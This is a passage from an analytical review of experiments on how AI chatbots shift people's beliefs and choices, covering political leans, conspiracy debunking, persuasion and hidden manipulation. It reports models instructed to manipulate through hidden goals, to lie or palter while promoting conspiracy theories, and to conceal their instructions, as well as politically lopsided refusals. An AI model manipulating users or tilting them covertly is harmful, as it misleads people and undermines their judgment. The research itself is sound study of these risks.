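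The researchers then had GPT-4o score the transcripts using instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and compared the scores with the size of the belief change. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none of them statistically significant. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in belief change.

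*Measuring Models' Manipulation*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, correctly reports that the detectors had almost no correlation with belief change, and it mentions the exception. But it gives the median shift as 3.3 points, whereas in the paper 3.3 is the mean and the median is near zero. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a minority of large changes could have produced most of the mean.

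Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still classify language as their designers intended. Someone can recognise flattery or pressure and ignore it, and a plain fact can change someone's mind without triggering any detector. The number of persuasive techniques in a chatbot's reply may therefore be a poor measure of its influence.

Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly. Four models read each transcript and estimated the participant's final rating, and the changes they predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. However, the models also saw the participant's first rating, and some of their success probably came from that rather than from the conversation. A person who starts at 95, for example, can rise by only 5 points but can fall much further. Even the best model, GPT-4o, was off by about 14 points on average.

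The conversations may have had an effect even though the correlation is weak. If 1,000 people all read the same summary of a strike, its wording couldn't predict which of them would change their minds the most, because it was the same for everyone. The summary might still raise their average rating.

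## Experiments with models that were given no side to take

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose participants resembled the student with the strike summary. The 1,912 participants, all Americans, read about two events in US history. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of protests in 1968 by a student coalition called the Third World Liberation Front, which wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of color.

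Each participant read about both events in one of four versions, chosen at random. One version came from Wikipedia and the other three from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

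After each text, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
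| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

People who read GPT-4o's default version, which it wrote without being asked to take a side, ended up slightly more liberal than people who read Wikipedia's. The difference was about half as large as with the deliberately liberal version. With about 480 people per version, the margin of error is roughly 0.13 SD either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.27 SD.

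Shu and colleagues found no clear effect of the default summary among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately. This could be because the groups were smaller. If they were equal in size, the margin of error would be about 0.22 SD, too wide to detect an effect of 0.14. But a further statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect within the groups, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

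Karell says in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that he had seen a good chance of finding no effect. He suspects the summaries had an effect because few people know much about these two events, and that a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably have had none. This fits the idea that people resist influence mainly by checking what they read against what they already believe, although the researchers didn't test a famous event. In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts, which only experiments lasting weeks could show.

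### What a comparison with Wikipedia can show

The 0.14 SD is a difference between two texts and doesn't measure how far either is from a neutral account. In *Generating the Past*, which appears to describe the same experiment, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) write that they don't believe any source, including Wikipedia, can be unbiased. They chose Wikipedia because people actually consult it. Every group read something, so the default summary may have made its readers more liberal, Wikipedia may have made its readers more conservative, or both.

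The choice of reference also changes the measured effects of the deliberately slanted versions. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal version moved readers by 0.21 points and the conservative version by 0.11, which makes GPT-4o look better at liberal persuasion. Compared with the default summary, the liberal version moved them by about 0.10 points and the conservative version by 0.21. The first comparison is useful for studying what happens when people switch from Wikipedia to a chatbot, and the second for studying what a slanted prompt adds to a chatbot's usual answer.

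Two summaries could also favour one side by accident. To check this, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. The model tended to frame these in a liberal way too, even when the prompt didn't mention a historian, so a lean acquired in training is a better explanation than chance.

### Where a political lean comes from

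In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 language models to vote 100 times each in the US presidential race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, before Biden withdrew. Sixteen of them chose Biden, the Democrat, every time. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, chose him 84 times.

The voting prompts allowed no answer except a name, so the researchers also asked ordinary questions about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics. The models refused to describe negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. Their answers about positive effects averaged 170 words for Biden and 147 for Trump. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the policies.

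A comparison between two versions of the same model is easier to interpret. Potter and colleagues put their policy questions to three base models, which are pretrained but not tuned, and to the tuned versions of the same models. A program then scored the tone of each answer. On questions that were simply about what a candidate's policies were, the gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 in the base models and 0.184 in the tuned ones. On questions about negative effects, it was 0.012 and 0.117. So the base models already leaned towards Biden, and tuning strengthened that lean.

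The votes are weaker evidence. The base version of Mistral AI's Mixtral chose Biden 47 times out of 100, while its tuned version chose him every time. But the base version of Llama 3 chose Trump only when his name came first in the prompt, which suggests it was picking the first option rather than favoring Trump. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 chose Biden every time with or without tuning.

Potter and colleagues couldn't identify which part of tuning increased the lean. They say the original lean might come from the modern web text that models learn from, which may be more liberal than older writing. They also tested 11 models, including Grok, on other contests, such as Kamala Harris against Trump and Labour against the Conservatives in Britain, and again found an overall lean to the left. Language models don't have to lean left, though, since Grok favored Republicans in the 2026 midterm test.

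Developers can also reduce a model's political lean after training. Potter and colleagues did this in two Llama 3.1 models by altering the internal numbers the models compute as they write. Before the change, the smaller model declined to list benefits of Trump's policies on immigration enforcement but answered the same question about Biden's. Afterwards, it gave benefits and drawbacks of both presidents' policies. The researchers published only a few such examples and left a full comparison to later work.

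### Five exchanges about Biden and Trump

To find out whether such a lean affects voters, Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered voters in May and June 2024. Of these, 695 explained why they preferred one candidate and then had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The other 240, the control group, wrote down their thoughts about the candidates without talking to a chatbot. Before and after, everyone divided 100% between Biden and Trump to show how far they leaned towards each.

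The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, nor did they tell them which candidate to favour. But the prompt did tell the models to lead the discussion, to include their own subjective thoughts on both candidates' policies in every reply, and not to reveal this instruction. The voters therefore heard an opinion five times, which might not have happened in ordinary use of the same models.

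In one conversation, a participant complained that Biden was too passive. Claude 3 Opus replied that Trump's style had seemed to create a lot of chaos and that Biden's more measured approach might be what the country needed. It also said that Biden could be bolder on some issues and gave Trump credit for a strong economy before the pandemic. On average, all three models favoured Biden, even when talking to Trump supporters.

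| Initial preference | People | Average lean towards Biden, before | After | Moved towards Biden | Moved towards Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 312 | 8.1% | 10.6% | 58 | 15 |
| Neutral | 66 | 50% | 54.2% | 16 | 2 |
| Biden | 317 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 21 | 23 |

The average lean towards Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. If we count anyone above 50% for a candidate as a voter for that candidate, Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6% of the group. That growth makes the change look larger than it was, because it came from just 36 people who switched between Trump, neutral and Biden. Four in five participants didn't move. The Trump supporters who moved towards Biden shifted by about 16 points on average.

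The rise from 0.7% to 4.6% also compares the same 695 people before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group. The researchers did use the control group when they measured the average lean. Relative to that group, it rose by 1.5 points with Llama 3, 1.7 with Claude 3 Opus and 2.3 with GPT-4 Turbo, each with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But people apparently weren't randomly assigned to the control group or a chatbot, which weakens this comparison. Most of the control group took part on different days from the people who talked to a chatbot, although the two groups were similar in their demographics and starting preferences.

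Potter and colleagues write that the effect was stronger than those found in many studies of traditional campaigning, but they acknowledge that differences in method make direct comparison difficult. They measured the effect straight after the conversation, and they note that campaign effects tend to fade and to be smaller close to an election.

### Why the cause of the shift is unclear

The obvious explanation is that the models favoured Biden and this moved some voters towards him. The changes among voters with different initial preferences fit this explanation. If the conversations had only made people less extreme, Biden supporters should have shifted towards Trump, but on average they did not shift. Among neutral voters, those who received more strongly pro-Biden replies also shifted further towards Biden.

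But the strength of the lean doesn't fully explain how far people moved. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden of the three models and GPT-4 Turbo the least, yet GPT-4 Turbo had the largest estimated effect. Among Trump supporters, there was no clear relation between how pro-Biden the replies were and how far people moved. One participant whose support for Trump fell said the AI had made valid points and wasn't biased, while another complained that it sounded like a Democrat. A mild lean may move opponents more than a strong one, but this is only a guess, because the differences between the models are within the margin of error.

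People also felt warmer towards both candidates afterwards. On a ten-point scale, Biden's average rating rose by 0.28 and Trump's by 0.12, with no clear change in the control group. Potter and colleagues think this may be because the models said positive things about both. If so, some of the influence did not come from the models' political lean.

Trust in AI also seems to have mattered. Participants who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while less trusting participants moved 1.0. People may be less wary of a source they like, but the two groups probably differed in other ways.

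The experiment can't separate these explanations because talking to a chatbot differed from writing alone in many ways. The models supplied facts, gave opinions, answered objections and were generally polite. Supporters of the two candidates may also have differed in how open they were to changing their minds. To isolate the effect of the model's lean, the researchers would have needed another group who talked to the same model with its lean removed or reversed. To isolate the effect of its opinions, they would have needed a group whose model discussed the same policies without giving opinions. They used a single prompt and say that other prompts might weaken or reverse the effect.

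### Advice about inflation

A conversation can also affect what people do without changing their beliefs much. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, started from the puzzle that people's spending responds less to their expectations than standard economic models predict. Someone might expect higher inflation without knowing whether to buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of a bank account. The economists suspected that many such people do nothing, and that advice would change how they act on their expectations.

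In July 2026, they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to four groups:

- The first group received figures on past inflation.
- The second had a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving.
- The third received the figures and had the conversation.
- The control group received neither.

The researchers used the figures to change people's expectations and the conversation to change the advice people had. By comparing all four groups, they could measure whether the same change in expectations affected spending differently when people had talked to the assistant. Suppose the figures make people expect higher inflation, and those who see only the figures plan to spend $40 more a month before prices rise. If the figures add only $10 a month among people who also talk to the assistant, the conversation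 has reduced the response by $30 a month.

Most participants asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how participants' expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the five-minute conversation had little effect on how uncertain they were about inflation, how they explained it or how well they understood economic concepts.

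The assistant regularly recommended cutting back, which is a kind of slant, although it may also be sound advice for a household in debt. It is less clear whether the assistant had an aim. In Austin's terms, recommending that someone spend less is an act of advising, and people who give advice usually want others to follow it. But the participants had asked the assistant about their budgets, and it may have recommended thrift only because its training made that answer likely.

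A field experiment on property taxes also found a change in behaviour. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave households access to a chatbot that could help them appeal against their property tax. Access raised the share who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. Transcripts and click records suggest that the chatbot helped people evaluate the information they had and act on it. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households.

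The figure leaves out appeals that people filed through an agent, so some of these households might have appealed anyway and only saved the agent's fee. Practical help also affects whether people act, since a chatbot that makes appealing easier will lead to more appeals even if it never says whether appealing is a good idea.

### Telling information from a tilt

A chatbot informs people when it brings their beliefs closer to the facts, and tilts them when it moves them towards one side regardless of the facts. The same answer can do both, and a shift in average opinion doesn't show whether people were informed, tilted or both.

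The history experiment provides some evidence on this, because it also included a short quiz about the two events. Karell and colleagues report that readers of the default AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of Wikipedia, a much larger gap than in their opinions. In a smaller experiment with 193 people, readers of a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle strike outscored readers of an expert-written blog post by the same amount. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may be why people remembered more. Telling readers that an AI had written the text made no clear difference to their scores.

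Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also did better on the quiz than readers of Wikipedia, and the conservative group did slightly better than the other two AI groups. But the liberal and conservative groups' opinions moved in opposite directions, so knowing more of the quiz answers can't explain which way people moved. The difference between the two groups must come from the slant.

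The result for the default version is less clear, because its readers remembered more than Wikipedia's readers and also held more liberal opinions. Remembering more about the strikers and the students could explain some of the 0.14 SD difference. The conservative version counts against this explanation, since its readers also remembered more but ended up more conservative. However, the quiz covered only facts that appeared in every version, and a summary can also influence its readers through a fact that the other versions leave out, as in the calculation with three facts for a claim and one against.

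The voting experiment can't show whether voters moved because they learned something or because the model favoured Biden, since there is no correct level of support for him to compare against. One voter might move five points towards Biden after learning something true about his record on jobs, and another because Claude 3 Opus kept praising his temperament, but the results would look the same. The inflation experiment did measure understanding separately from spending. Participants' understanding barely changed, so learning economics probably doesn't explain why they acted differently.

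Questions with a known answer make the distinction easier to test. Suppose that before reading about the Seattle strike, some people guess that 20,000 workers took part and others guess 200,000. An accurate answer should raise the first group's estimate and lower the second's, bringing both closer to 65,000. An answer slanted towards the strikers might raise both. This test works only if some people start with guesses that are too low and others with guesses that are too high. If almost everyone guesses too low, accurate and slanted answers would both raise the estimates, and the researchers would have to check whether people ended up closer to the right number or went past it.

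Researchers could also compare a chatbot with web search by having two groups look up the same political questions, one with each tool, and then testing their knowledge and asking their opinions. If both groups knew the same amount and held the same views, the chatbot would have had no more effect than searching, but both tools could still have influenced people. To check for that, the researchers would need a third group that looked nothing up, which the history experiment also lacked.

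Researchers could also do without a neutral text by giving the same question to two models with opposite leans, such as the versions of GPT and Grok that favoured different parties in 2026. If both groups of readers changed their views in the same direction, the change they shared could be the effect of information. If their views moved apart, at least one model must have tilted its readers or left out something important.

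## Experiments that remove the aim to persuade but keep the facts

Most conspiracy theories are false, which makes them useful for separating the effects of information from those of persuasion. An accurate answer should weaken someone's belief that NASA faked the moon landings even if the answer isn't meant to persuade. Researchers can therefore tell a chatbot to inform without trying to persuade, and measure how much of its effect remains.

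*Just the facts* reports two experiments, with 1,290 and 903 American adults who each believed a conspiracy theory. The same researchers had found in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI model could substantially reduce such beliefs, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had assumed that believers protect their theories from evidence. The new experiments tested which part of the conversation caused the reduction.

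### Removing one ingredient at a time

In the first experiment, participants described a theory they found credible and explained why they believed it. GPT-4 condensed this into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three exchanges with GPT-4 and rated the same sentence again. The researchers analysed only people who started at 50 or above, and the average starting rating was 81.8.

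In the baseline version, the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people to stop believing the theory, and it argued with reasons and evidence. Seven other versions each changed one feature. If belief fell less than in the baseline, the missing feature probably contributed to the effect. If it fell about as much, that feature wasn't needed for a large effect.

| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
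|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-4 tried to persuade, using evidence | 10.9 | |
| Inform only | GPT-4 had instructions to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| No facts | GPT-4 tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Short replies | GPT-4 wrote about half as much | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Disclosed aim | Participants knew GPT-4 would try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
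| Debate | Participants expected a debate with GPT-4 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| General statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Early rating | Participants rated the theory before explaining their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |

A positive number in the last column means belief fell further than in the baseline. These figures adjust for differences in starting belief, so they don't exactly match the differences between the averages.

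The last two versions check whether lower ratings mean that people believe the theory less. Suppose someone thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave, and GPT-4 explains that a rod held it up. If the sentence they rate mentions the flag, they might rate it lower and still believe in the hoax. But belief fell about as much when the sentence left out such evidence, so people seem to have changed their minds about the theory itself.

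### A model told to inform

In the inform-only version, GPT-4's instructions were to "provide accurate information about the state of the evidence". Belief fell by 11.62 points. After adjustment for starting belief, the drop was 0.55 points larger than with the persuading model (95% interval −3.73 to 4.88), so the informing model could have been anywhere from almost 4 points less effective to almost 5 points more effective.

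The interval is wide because only 127 people talked to the informing model. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the effect. If trying to persuade added 2 or 3 points, the researchers would probably have missed it. They also calculated that the data were about nine times as likely if the two versions were equally effective as they would be if the versions differed, but this ratio depends on how large a difference one expects beforehand. It is fairly safe to conclude that most of the effect didn't depend on the instruction to persuade.

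The instruction to inform also changed how GPT-4 wrote. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five types. When told to inform, GPT-4 did much less to build rapport, for example by validating the participant or looking for common ground (a difference of 1.4 SD). But it rebutted participants' claims about as much as when told to persuade. Belief fell by a similar amount under both instructions, so building rapport doesn't seem to have contributed much to the effect.

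### A model without facts

Only the no-facts version was clearly weaker. The researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people and make clear that it thought the theory was false, but not to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other reasoning. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of these conversations, GPT-4 began by asking participants to think about the people affected by the events in question, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

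When GPT-4 tried to persuade people without using facts, belief fell by 3.8 points, about a third of the baseline effect. Among people who started above 50, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline. GPT-4 therefore reduced belief much less than when it gave facts without being told to persuade.

It is harder to say which facts mattered, because the prompt banned evidence and reasoning together. Having some information seems to have mattered more than how much there was. When GPT-4 kept its replies short, it made 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26, and belief appeared to fall at least as much as in the baseline.

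Two other results suggest that the facts mattered. Belief fell further in conversations where GPT-4 rebutted people's claims more or cited more sources, while rapport made no difference. This is only a correlation, and GPT-4 may have found better evidence against some theories than others. When asked what had persuaded them, most participants whose belief had fallen mentioned facts, evidence or logic. But people often don't know why they changed their minds, and it is easier to credit an argument than to admit being swayed by a chatbot's charm.

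### Disclosing the aim

In the disclosed-aim version, participants read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their theory was not true. If people discount speakers who have something to gain, this warning should have weakened the effect. Belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not clearly different from the baseline, but the interval includes a reduction in the effect of up to 6 points.

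The wording of the warning may explain some of this. Right after learning that the AI would try to persuade them, participants read that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". The researchers gave the same reassurance in the baseline, where they didn't mention the aim. A stronger test would leave out the reassurance, or tell people who had instructed the AI and why.

### One message, or a different subject

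The second experiment used GPT-5.2, a newer model. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the baseline version. Some participants instead read a single message that GPT-5.2 had written in response to their reasons, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. A back-and-forth conversation may therefore help a little, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

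A third group talked to GPT-5.2 about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in their conspiracy theory fell by only 1.4 points. The control group was needed because the researchers had selected people with high ratings, and someone who gives an unusually high rating once will often give a lower one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. The comparison shows that neither this tendency nor talking to an AI about something else accounts for much of the fall in the other groups.

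The second experiment had no inform-only version, so this research includes no direct comparison between a conversation with an informing model and an unrelated conversation. Subtracting 1.4 from 11.6 suggests an effect of about 10 points, but the two figures come from different experiments and models.

In the first experiment, participants who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world still lowered their ratings by 8 points on average in the versions that used evidence. Such firm beliefs should have moved much less if people resist influence mainly by checking claims against what they already believe. In the second experiment, having heard arguments against the theory before made no clear difference, possibly because believers had heard general criticism of their theory but not an answer to the particular evidence that convinced them.

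### The aim was gone but the direction was not

Although the researchers removed the instruction to persuade, the informing model still argued against people's theories. Its prompt told it to explain why the claims behind the theory were true or false, address the participant's own claims in detail, and say what this meant for the theory overall. When a theory is false, a model that follows these instructions will produce a series of counterarguments.

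The experiment therefore tests conversation that has no aim to persuade but still favors one side. The result may not carry over to questions where accurate facts support both sides, such as whether the minimum wage should rise. A model told only to inform people about the minimum wage might leave average opinion unchanged, or it might shift opinion through its choice of facts.

The conversations also differed from ordinary use because GPT-4 received each participant's starting rating and reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot about the moon landings doesn't usually explain why they're suspicious, so they might get a less relevant answer.

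### When the instruction conflicts with the facts

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants chose a theory they were unsure about. In one experiment, GPT-4o had its normal safeguards but was allowed to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. On average, the model was not clearly more persuasive when arguing against the theories, even though about nine in ten of them were false.

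In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued against the theories, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but when it argued for them, belief rose by only 4.6 points. An AI fact-checker rated 6% of its claims in favour of the theories as false, compared with 23% in the earlier experiment.

Some of this reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect it had without the accuracy instruction. Costello and colleagues think the reduction came largely from non-compliance, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If GPT-4o had always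 complied, belief would have risen by about 0.64 × 11.9 = 7.6 points. Weaker arguments would then account for about 4 points of the reduction, and non-compliance for about 3.

GPT-5.2 went further, arguing against the theories in most conversations even though the researchers had told it to promote them, allowed it to invent evidence and given it no accuracy instruction. Belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the theories as instructed and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. An operator's aim therefore doesn't guarantee the direction of the influence.

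The remaining rise of 4.6 points shows that mostly accurate claims can still mislead. Costello and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o emphasised suggestive facts and left out context, a tactic known as paltering. The summary with three facts for a claim and one against works the same way. Together with "Just the facts", this suggests that a model's aim matters mainly because it affects which facts the model selects. A model told to debunk a false theory and a model told to describe it accurately will choose many of the same facts, so it makes little difference which instruction they get. A model told to promote the theory has to choose different ones.

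### What deliberate persuasion can achieve

Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how large an effect a model can have when told to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, in conversations that together covered 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and varied how it should argue.

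An AI told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Some psychological strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, moved opinions less than the simple instruction did. Tailoring the arguments to each person added only about half a point. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

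Hackenburg and colleagues argue that factual density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, explains much of what makes a model persuasive. Across the strategies they compared, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of opinion change. But accuracy fell when models were told to concentrate on facts. An AI fact-checker rated 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. They may just result from a model producing more claims than it can reliably get right.

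The short replies in "Just the facts" don't fit this pattern very well. GPT-4 made about 8.5 fewer claims per conversation in that version, which at 0.3 points per claim would predict a loss of about 2.6 points, but the interval rules out a loss of more than about 1.5. The comparison is rough because the two projects counted claims differently and covered different subjects. Still, a model asked to be brief might keep its best evidence and drop the rest, in which case the number of facts would matter less than which ones it keeps.

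The evidence from election campaigns is also mixed. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied models that argued for candidates in three countries. According to *Just the facts*, barring the models from making factual claims greatly reduced their effect in Canada and Poland. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, which could also reduce its effect. The same objection applies to the no-facts version of GPT-4.

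In two experiments with 19,145 Americans, Chen and colleagues instead told models to concentrate on facts, using the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues. The instruction made no clear difference overall. It seemed to increase the effects of Claude and Grok, but it roughly halved GPT-5's, from 20 percentage points to 11. The models could also use facts without the instruction, so these results don't mean that facts are unimportant.

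Chen and colleagues also compared AI models with campaign advertisements. On whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower in-state college fees, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation ran to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. Some of the AI's advantage may come from people spending longer on the subject.

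A later paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations each. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in text, since they couldn't use their voice or manner.

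Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that the choice of persuasive strategy made little difference. This fits the idea that much of the effect comes from the arguments themselves rather than the technique. But none of these experiments can show how much the instruction to persuade adds, because every model that discussed the issue was told to persuade. Researchers would need to compare these models with one that discussed the same political issues without trying to change anyone's mind.

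### Whether people argue back

Tomaino found that people argue back less when they believe their partner is an AI. If so, people would resist an AI's claims less, whether or not it was trying to persuade them. But the model in Tomaino's research had instructions to persuade, so the finding doesn't show that the same happens when someone asks an unmodified chatbot for information.

It is also unclear how much arguing back protects people. In the debate version of "Just the facts", participants expected that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other, which should have encouraged them to argue. Their belief fell about as much as in the baseline. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conspiracy beliefs fell by a similar amount whether people thought they were talking to a human expert or knew they were talking to an AI.

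Across three experiments, the effect on conspiracy beliefs was about 2 points larger for each step up on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but it was still nearly 11 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Believing that the source is an AI may make its facts somewhat more or less convincing, but most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in AI.

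### Models told to manipulate and models given only a goal

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) kept the model's aim to persuade but varied its methods. They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. About a third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning their support for the policy, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative techniques. Another third talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but the prompt left out the instructions to manipulate and told it not to deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

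In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. So a goal can produce some manipulative language without any instruction to use it, although the experiment doesn't show how often a model with no goal would use such language.

The difference in language often made no detectable difference to people's choices:

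- On public policy, both models changed people's views more than the cards did, and neither was clearly better than the other.
- On investments, the model told to manipulate was better at strengthening preferences that people already had. The two models did equally well, as far as the researchers could tell, at reversing preferences and at getting people to invest a bonus payment.
- On health supplements, the model told to manipulate reversed more preferences than either the other model or the cards. The model with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

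Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with smaller changes in belief, and attacks on other groups with larger ones. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Still, Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more manipulative language doesn't necessarily make a model more successful. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that signs of manipulation in a transcript barely predicted how much people were influenced.

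Both models aimed to bring about a particular choice and argued for one side, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model has no such aim. The cards were also one-sided, so where a model did better than the cards, the result shows what a conversation can add to one-sided reading. The poor result on health may be partly due to the cards used there, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group. People may have found these more convincing than the search results and analysts' opinions on the other cards.

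## Experiments that hide a lean in ordinary help

People often use AI systems for practical tasks, such as drafting a reply, analysing data or choosing a book. As a by-product, this help may change what they think or choose. To study this, several groups of researchers have secretly instructed an assistant to favour one side while it helped users with a task.

Suppose students have to write a paragraph on whether a general strike was justified, using an assistant that offers to finish their sentences. A coin flip decides whether each student's assistant tends to favour the strikers or the employers. The assistants are otherwise the same, so a clear gap between the two groups' views afterwards would come from the lean.

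### An assigned lean as a stand-in

These experiments matter here mainly for what they suggest about trained-in leans, which are harder to study directly. Developers don't usually release pairs of models that are identical except for their lean, and models from two different companies also differ in style and knowledge. When researchers assign the lean themselves, they can use a single model, choose the direction at random and know which way to expect users to move.

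The substitute is only relevant if models acquire leans without being told to. They do on some subjects, as in GPT-4o's default summaries of the Seattle strike. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested data analysis by agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as writing and running code. The prompts were neutral and left the choice of method open, and the paper reports framing effects in the analyses that aligned with the agents' prior expectations.

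In one medical task, the agents had to decide whether to adjust for things, such as medication use, that happened after patients were exposed to a possible cause of disease. If an exposure makes people ill partly by changing which drugs they take, adjusting for drug use will hide part of the harm. The paper concludes that the effects depend on how much discretion the agent has and may shrink when the user makes clear which analysis is right. A trained-in lean probably matters most when users leave a decision open.

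An assigned lean is often stronger than a trained-in one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) chose a strong lean because they wanted to explore how much a model could affect opinions. Their first prompt instructed the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. But when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions shifted to match, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to restore the lean. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so its lean might disappear for users who disagree with it.

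A lean that comes from training may also be less consistent than one produced by an instruction. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model's opinions may vary by user, product and context. An instruction to explain why social media is bad is also fairly close to an instruction to persuade, although it doesn't mention changing anyone's mind.

The experiments may also understate influence in real use, because a lean trained into a model lasts as long as someone uses that model and may push millions of users the same way.

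### Writing with an opinionated assistant

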